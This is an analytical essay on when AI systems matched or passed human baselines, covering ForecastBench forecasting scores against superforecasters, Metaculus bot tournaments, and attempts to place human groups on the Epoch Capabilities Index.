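Forecasting tests ask about events that haven't happened yet, which avoids faulty answer keys and means nobody can memorise the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known test of this kind for AI, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Every two weeks, models receive new yes-or-no questions and give a probability for each. Half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The rest are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, inflation rates and counts of riots.

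The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Even an ideal forecaster can't reach zero if some events are unpredictable. If every event in the test has a true probability of 80%, the best possible average is 0.16.

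The questions keep changing, and a low score may only mean that a forecaster got an easy set, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market's own forecast. Someone who scores 0.10 where the market scored 0.15 gets −0.05, which beats the +0.02 of someone who scores 0.04 where the market scored 0.02. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model uses everyone's scores to estimate how hard each question is and how good each forecaster is. The institute then adds back an average difficulty so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

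### The public and the superforecasters

Both human baselines come from 200 questions asked in July 2024. To represent the public, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person had an hour for 20 questions, and each question got about 49 answers. The expert group was 39 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They had nine days, and each question got about eight forecasts, though some got only three. Each group was scored on its median forecast.

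The superforecasters scored 0.096 and the public 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, with a margin of error of more than 0.02. If matching means only that there is no detectable difference, AI had already matched the public in 2024. By October 2025 it was clearly ahead. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that month in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public median had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd.

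### A projection for November 2026

Superforecasters still led in October 2025, with an adjusted score of 0.081 (lower is better) against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' scores, which were improving by 0.016 a year. They projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

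If the superforecasters' score were 0.005 lower, models improving by 0.016 a year would need about four more months to match it. The original margin of error for the superforecasters' score was 0.020 in either direction, or 15 months. That margin overstates the uncertainty, because some of it comes from which questions the superforecasters happened to get, and the difficulty adjustment removes part of that.

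The published superforecaster baseline changed by 0.005, although no superforecaster had made a new forecast. In March 2026, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gave scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best models. The gap had narrowed from 0.020 to 0.017, but the updated trend line projected parity in March 2027, four months later than before.

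In the same post, changing only the scale moved the date to May 2027. The new scale, the Brier Index, is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The ranking stays the same, but a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence about on which scale progress is closer to linear.

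Superforecasters expected a later date. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning.

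AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, or the date could be March if a temporary lead counts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead in March on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, but that three of them had fallen back by mid-April as more questions resolved. On market questions, Cassi's system first passed the superforecasters on 29 June, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data.

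*AIA Forecaster* reported results indistinguishable from superforecasters' in November 2025. But a system built in 2025 answers the superforecasters' questions after the outcomes are known, so its web searches may reveal them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, concludes that none had been tested rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or chance.

### "Not distinguishable from" and "better than"

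The July announcement relied on a statistical test comparing each system's accuracy with the superforecasters'. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI's and Google DeepMind's systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. All are above 0.05, the level below which a difference is usually called statistically significant.

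A test with too little data can miss a real gap. Suppose the standard error of the difference between a model and the superforecasters is 0.010, and models improve by 0.016 a year. A one-sided test at the 5% level misses gaps smaller than about 0.016, so models become "not distinguishable" from superforecasters about a year before they are equally good, and demonstrably better about a year after. With four times as many independent questions, the standard error halves and both intervals shrink to about six months. More data therefore makes the parity date later and the superiority date earlier. A stricter test of parity would set a margin in advance, such as 0.005, and require evidence that the true gap is smaller than that.

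A simpler rule is to ask which score is higher, and by that rule the best AI was still just behind superforecasters in autumn 2026. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI. Kučinskas and colleagues had found that the best models gained 2.4 points in a year, a pace that would close the 0.1-point gap in about two weeks. The projections for November 2026 and May 2027 were also for equal scores, so the July announcement doesn't show that parity arrived early.

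| Human baseline on ForecastBench | Crossing rule | When AI met it |
|---|---|---|
| Public median | Not distinguishable | 2024 |
| Public median | Higher score | By October 2025 |
| Superforecasters, dataset questions | Equal or higher score | May 2026 |
| Superforecasters, market questions | Higher score | June 2026 |
| Superforecasters, all questions | Not distinguishable | By July 2026 |
| Superforecasters, all questions | Higher score | Not by autumn 2026 |

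Even an AI score better than the human one could be luck, because hundreds of AI entries compete against a single human score. A respondent to the February survey warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". In July, the institute cautiously wrote that its results fitted parity better than outperformance. Alexander (2026) was less careful in November, citing the institute's post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans.

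The two rules could also give very different results in the long run. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander discusses a prediction by the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think much of the remaining error is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit. If they are right, AI could match superforecasters in 2026 and never clearly beat them on such questions.

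### The dispute over the frozen baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied to the announcement within days. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the baseline is a July 2024 snapshot of individuals who worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. In the company's normal work, superforecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their estimates as news arrives. In an earlier critique, the company said that a basic client project uses at least 16 forecasters per question, about twice as many as ForecastBench had.

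The superforecasters worked alone for about half of the nine days, and then Karger and colleagues let them see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question. That is still much less collaboration than in an established team. The lack of later updates seems fair for comparing forecasts made at one moment, since models also submit theirs by a deadline, but it matters more for finding out whether AI can replace the service that Good Judgment sells.

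The baseline's age is a more serious problem for ForecastBench than for MATH or GPQA Diamond. Human scores on those two tests are also old, but new models can still be tested on the questions people answered, whereas the outcomes of the superforecasters' questions are now known. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues compared them through other models whose questions overlapped. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Developers have also had two years to study the types of dataset question, which were new to the superforecasters. The old forecasts also don't show how well superforecasters would do with today's AI tools.

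The superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. Dominus traces the fall to the average difficulty that the institute adds back, which rose by 37% as the mix of questions changed. Their adjusted score before that step stayed the same. That score is based on only 57 market questions, which count for as much in their overall score as 521 forecasts on dataset questions.

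The institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like judgement because they often concern novel, one-off events. Good Judgment also disputes this, pointing out that they include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can answer mostly from climate data. If AI's advantage is in handling data, such questions make it appear to match human forecasters earlier without showing much about its geopolitical judgement.

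The summary statistic pushes the date the other way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, a copy of Bastani and colleagues' post on a forum, objected that it compares one model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any particular member. We can calculate the size of this effect for a crowd's mean forecast, which should behave much like its median:

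average individual Brier score = Brier score of the mean forecast + variance of the individual forecasts.

If superforecasters' answers to a question typically differ from their mean by 10 percentage points, the variance is 0.01, so the average individual would score 0.01 worse than the group. Models improving by 0.016 a year would pass that person seven or eight months before passing the group. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

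### Copying the market

Both people and models could see a market forecast when they answered market questions. Copying it was a good strategy for many models. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't discuss whether the leading systems also copy market forecasts.

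Copying the market price can't explain Cassi's lead. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted the market price from the prompt would have had a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions in August. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.9 or lower. The institute's own basic models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

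Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and slightly more accurate. Of these entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Both beat the market when tested on their own, without the correction, so their forecasts may well have contained information that the price did not.

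Access to the market forecast may also affect when AI passed the public. The models that passed the public in the October 2025 result had that forecast. Harford puts language models without special tuning at just over 61 on the Brier Index, below the 62.8 for an ordinary human forecast. His figure is probably for models without the market forecast, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

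The Financial Times tested whether AI could improve on the market when forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based sources, while superforecasters beat the market. The backtest began with November 2024, and the Federal Reserve makes only about eight rate decisions a year, so the result is limited evidence of a general human advantage.

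### A fresh human baseline

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids a frozen baseline by having its professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions as AI systems in every tournament. According to Metaculus, 173 bots took part in spring 2026 and 297 questions counted. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

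| Tournament | Bot team's score | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If matching the Pros only required a score not distinguishable from theirs, bots would have matched them at the end of 2024 and then fallen behind again for at least two tournaments. The 2026 results are much better evidence of parity because the gap in scores almost disappeared. In July, Good Judgment said Metaculus's Pros still led by a large margin, which was true in mid-2025 but not in 2026. However, the bots had still not outscored the Pros, and four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer tournament.

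The result also depends on which bots represent AI. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, about as far behind the Pros as the ten best bots had been in 2024. The date therefore applies to a team of the best bots, and a typical bot was still well behind the Pros.

Another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup, ranks individual people and bots on about 50 questions each season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot came third. On 20 August, with the summer contest unfinished, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares these contests to exhibition matches. De Neufville doesn't think they prove that bots are equal to people, despite working with Preseen, the company whose bot came third in the spring.

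The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would give ForecastBench a current human baseline. It had published no results by early December. The AI and human scores were only 0.1 points apart in the autumn, so a small change in the human baseline could put AI ahead or several months behind. Good Judgment argues that another round like the first would only produce another baseline that goes out of date. It wants an open competition in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers.

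## What happens when many human baselines are put on one scale?

A new round of superforecasts would update the human baseline on a single benchmark. Saying when AI passed experts in general requires combining baselines from many benchmarks, even though different people took each test and some tests are much harder than others. The most developed attempt builds on Ho and colleagues' scale, which places models and benchmarks together. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

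Each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. An S-curve links them to the model's score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the benchmark's slope is steep, a model with ability slightly above that difficulty scores close to 100%. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if each shares tests with other models.

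On GPQA Diamond, for example, Claude 2 scored 35% and Grok 4 scored 87%. Ho and colleagues estimate their abilities at 1.40 and 2.51. The S-curve through those two points has a slope of 2.27 and a difficulty of 1.67. Claude 3 Opus also has an ability of 1.67, so the curve predicts a score of 50%, and the model scored 50.4%. The curve is less accurate for GPT-4, predicting 46% when the model scored between 36% and 39%.

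Solving the formula for C gives the ability that corresponds to a score s:

C = D + (1/α) ln(s / (1 − s))

Human scores can also be converted to abilities on this scale. The 69.7% scored by OpenAI's panel corresponds to an ability of 2.04, just below GPT-4.5 at 2.09. The validators' 81.2% corresponds to 2.32, just above o1 at 2.28.

### People entered as if they were models

An ability score of 2.54 is hard to interpret on its own. Ho and colleagues suggest relating the scale to METR's time horizons, and estimate that one extra unit of ability corresponds to software tasks about 40 times as long. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried a more direct approach by adding groups of people to the data as if they were AI models.

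| Group | Human scores listed | Ability | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | 2.97 | None given |
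| Top performer | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The dates come from a straight line fitted to the three best models at each point in time, so they don't correspond to particular releases. They imply that AI gains about 0.8 units of ability a year, so an error of 0.1 in a group's ability moves its date by about a month and a half. The line would reach the level of the committee of experts in November 2025, but the strongest model in the Policy Lab's data was GPT-5, from August 2025, with an ability of 2.81.

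Nobody took all the tests listed for their group. The "skilled generalist" group combines scientists answering questions outside their field, one PhD student, annotators with bachelor's degrees, and computer science students using unfamiliar software.

### Two to four scores per group

Ho and colleagues excluded AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because estimates of their ability would be too uncertain. The same rule would exclude every human group except skilled generalists. The Policy Lab acknowledges that most groups have only two to four scores and calls this the most immediate bottleneck in its analysis.

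Some of the scores are also weak evidence. The 40% and 90% on MATH come from one person each, and the 89.8% for experts on MMLU is an estimate, because no experts took the test. The committee's 79.6% on PRBench Finance, a set of professional finance tasks, is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a score on the tasks.

The skilled generalists' score of 21.9% on GPQA Diamond causes a different problem, because it is below the 25% expected from guessing and the S-curve starts at zero. On the example curve, the generalists would have an ability of 1.11, while someone who guessed every answer would have 1.19.

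For domain experts, the Policy Lab used both GPQA Diamond figures, 69.7% and 81.2%. The fit counts them as two results for the same test-taker, which gives an estimate near their average, about 75%. On the example curve, using only the lower figure would move the date about two months earlier, and using only the higher one about two months later. Both shifts are small compared with the uncertainty about top performers.

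### Where the top performer's 4.53 comes from

The top-performer baseline combines the scores of the IMO medallist who took 20 MATH problems and the best player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photo was taken. Models had already passed the medallist's 90% by 2024, so MATH alone would put top performers close to o1, about two units lower than the Policy Lab does. Most of the difference must therefore come from the GeoBench player's score.

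An invented example shows how one score can dominate. Suppose someone scores 90% on each of two benchmarks. The first has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 3, which implies an ability of 2.2. The second has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 0.8, which implies an ability of 4.7. For an ability of 4.7, the model predicts nearly 100% on the first benchmark, about 10 points too high. For an ability of 2.2, it predicts 54% on the second, 36 points too low. The best fit is therefore close to 4.7, and the first benchmark hardly affects it.

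GeoBench is a poor choice for this role. Ho and colleagues list it among the benchmarks their method predicts badly, because Google's Gemini models do better on it than their general ability suggests and several Claude models do worse.

The Policy Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the top-performer date, but this leaves out uncertainty about the group's estimated ability of 4.53. If GeoBench has a slope of 1, a top player who scored 85% instead of 90% would lower that estimate by almost half a unit. The date would then be nearly seven months earlier, before the interval begins.

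### The eight missing benchmarks

Before fitting the scale, the Policy Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, SimpleBench, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA, PIQA, TriviaQA and VPCT, a test of visual physics. The Policy Lab describes these eight as easy for people but hard for AI. TriviaQA still appears in its list of human scores for the main analysis, so it is unclear whether the estimate of the average human's ability depends on two scores or three.

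With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans rank above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The scale measures difficulty by how models perform, so a puzzle that most models fail counts as hard even if nearly all people can solve it. Average humans mostly took tests of this kind and did well, while the experts mostly took science tests that are hard for people too.

The Policy Lab removed the benchmarks because a single scale requires people and AI to find roughly the same things difficult. We can safely assume that someone who solves PhD-level chemistry problems can also answer common-sense questions, but this is often false for AI. Missing data is also part of the problem. When the Policy Lab kept all the benchmarks but gave generalists and experts 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans. The average human's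 estimated ability was still too high, probably because almost no average people had taken the hard tests.

Removing these benchmarks is reasonable for a claim about technical and scientific questions, which is how the Policy Lab describes its result. But it also makes the average-human date much earlier. On ARC-AGI-1, AI didn't pass the average crowd worker until December 2024, and on SimpleBench it was only level with the average person in May 2026. The December 2022 date therefore applies to exam knowledge, not to the everyday reasoning that most people would expect an average person to be good at. The groups are in a sensible order after the removal, but that is weak evidence for the method, because the Policy Lab took out the benchmarks that had put them in the wrong order.

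### "Still employable"

A reader objected that in some sense the claims clearly aren't true, because average people, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The reader thought the group names obscured a simpler finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks.

The Policy Lab replied that reaching expert level on a benchmark doesn't mean a model can replace an expert. Benchmarks deliberately leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as ambiguity, social context and long projects that need repeated revision. The Policy Lab also defended the comparison by arguing that real experts took these tests and scored lower than the leading models, which is a fair defence for GPQA Diamond but not for MMLU.

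Later evidence supports the reader's point about jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores, though by the Policy Lab's dates AI had passed domain experts more than a year earlier.

### The 2027 projection so far

Models have kept up with the projection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150. They are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The Policy Lab's units seem to be smaller, at about 19 points each, judging by the gap between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5. The Policy Lab's top performers are 1.72 units above GPT-5, or an ECI of roughly 182 to 191, depending on which conversion is used.

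Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists a record of 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. From that score, at the pace of improvement since GPT-5, models would have reached the top-performer range between October 2027 and May 2028. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 on 9 November, above the earlier trend. The same calculation with the new record gives a date between April and September 2027.

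The index isn't precise enough to settle differences of a few months. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169. That three-point difference equals about two months of recent progress. Epoch AI had meanwhile adopted the method from Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), which estimates a range of plausible abilities for each model. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

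In March 2026, the Policy Lab wrote that AI still could not match elite individual performance. But in July, an OpenAI system beat all 12 AtCoder algorithm finalists in programming, 15 months before the projected date. The projection may therefore be right about how fast models improve on the index but wrong about when they pass the best people in a particular field.

### Four scales instead of one

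A single number hides differences even among AI models. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on a version of the index for mathematics but 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. People differ from models far more than models differ from one another. By the end of August, the Policy Lab had replaced its single scale with four.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rates every model and human group separately on each of four skills. Each benchmark has its own weights for the skills, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The S-curve now starts at the score expected from guessing, and the Policy Lab could restore the benchmarks that are easy for people.

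| Skill | Best models in August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | None needed |
| Long tasks done as an agent | About level with skilled generalists | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering tests | Untested | None given |

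The March projection for top performers was October 2027. There are now two dates, one for science that has already passed and one for puzzles in 2028. The Policy Lab also now counts the medallist's 90% on MATH as a domain expert's score, and has moved the 89.8% on MMLU from domain experts to top high-school students. It no longer lists OpenAI's 69.7% on GPQA Diamond.

The science result is hard to reconcile with scores on the individual tests. Every model since 2023 is above all the human groups on this scale, but in 2023 GPT-4 scored less than half as much as the expert validators on GPQA Diamond. The fit may attribute part of the experts' score to their other skills. Another likely reason is that experts scored only 43.3% on the chemistry section of WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The Policy Lab thinks the result reflects recall of facts from across a whole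 field more than the ability to do science.

Using four skills also requires more data than exists. Only 6% of the possible scores are available, and repeated runs disagreed about what the four skills were. To get a stable answer, the Policy Lab assumed that new releases in a model family tend to improve, and that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The results are therefore not evidence for that ranking of the two groups. Domain experts have no scores on the three benchmarks that best define the puzzle skill, so their 2027 date depends heavily on the assumption that they at least match generalists.

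Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average humans on puzzles but about to pass every group on long tasks. Perfect scores are also a problem, because an S-curve never reaches 100%. The Policy Lab enters the ARC-AGI-2 panel's 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that score alone implies an ability 2.3 units higher than 99% would. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raises the same problem for Epoch AI's index.

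Another approach is to rate each question on many kinds of difficulty before anyone answers it. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* uses such ratings and finds that in 2023 or 2024 language models surpassed good students aged 13 to 14 on every dimension where the two could be compared. This reference group is at least specific, since the students are roughly the top fifth of their age group.

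### Charts with one human line

The best-known charts of AI against people don't estimate difficulty at all. In Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, Kiela and colleagues (2023) rescale each benchmark separately:

rescaled score = (model − human) / |start − human|

Here "start" is the best model score in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so every curve begins at −1 and crosses the human level at 0. Our World in Data multiplies the same data by 100 and shows 12 benchmarks, with results up to 2023.

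Rescaling doesn't change when a model passes a given baseline. But the human score appears twice in the formula, so a different baseline changes the steepness of the curve as well as its crossing date. MATH isn't among the 12 benchmarks, but its two human baselines show the effect clearly. New Atlas gave the human baseline simply as 90%, the medallist's score. The table puts four results on Our World in Data's scale with each baseline:

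| Result on MATH | Raw score | Human = medallist (90%) | Human = PhD student (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the 2021 paper | 6.9% | −100 | −100 |
| Minerva, 2022 | 50.3% | −48 | +31 |
| GPT-4-based system, 2023 | 84.3% | −7 | +134 |
| o1, 2024 | 94.8% | +6 | +166 |

When the PhD student is the baseline, each point a model gains moves the curve two and a half times as far. A reader comparing how steep several curves are could easily mistake a low human baseline for rapid progress.

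For MMLU, one of the 12, the chart would show no crossing if it used the crowd workers' 34.5% as the human line. Even the first point would be above that line, because GPT-3 had already scored 43.9%.

Such charts can lead to very broad claims. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* criticises a *Nature* headline that accompanied one, arguing that the headline's claim depended on particular benchmarks. A chart could avoid part of the problem by keeping the raw scores and showing the human range as a band. For MATH, the curve would enter the band in June 2022 and leave it in May 2024.
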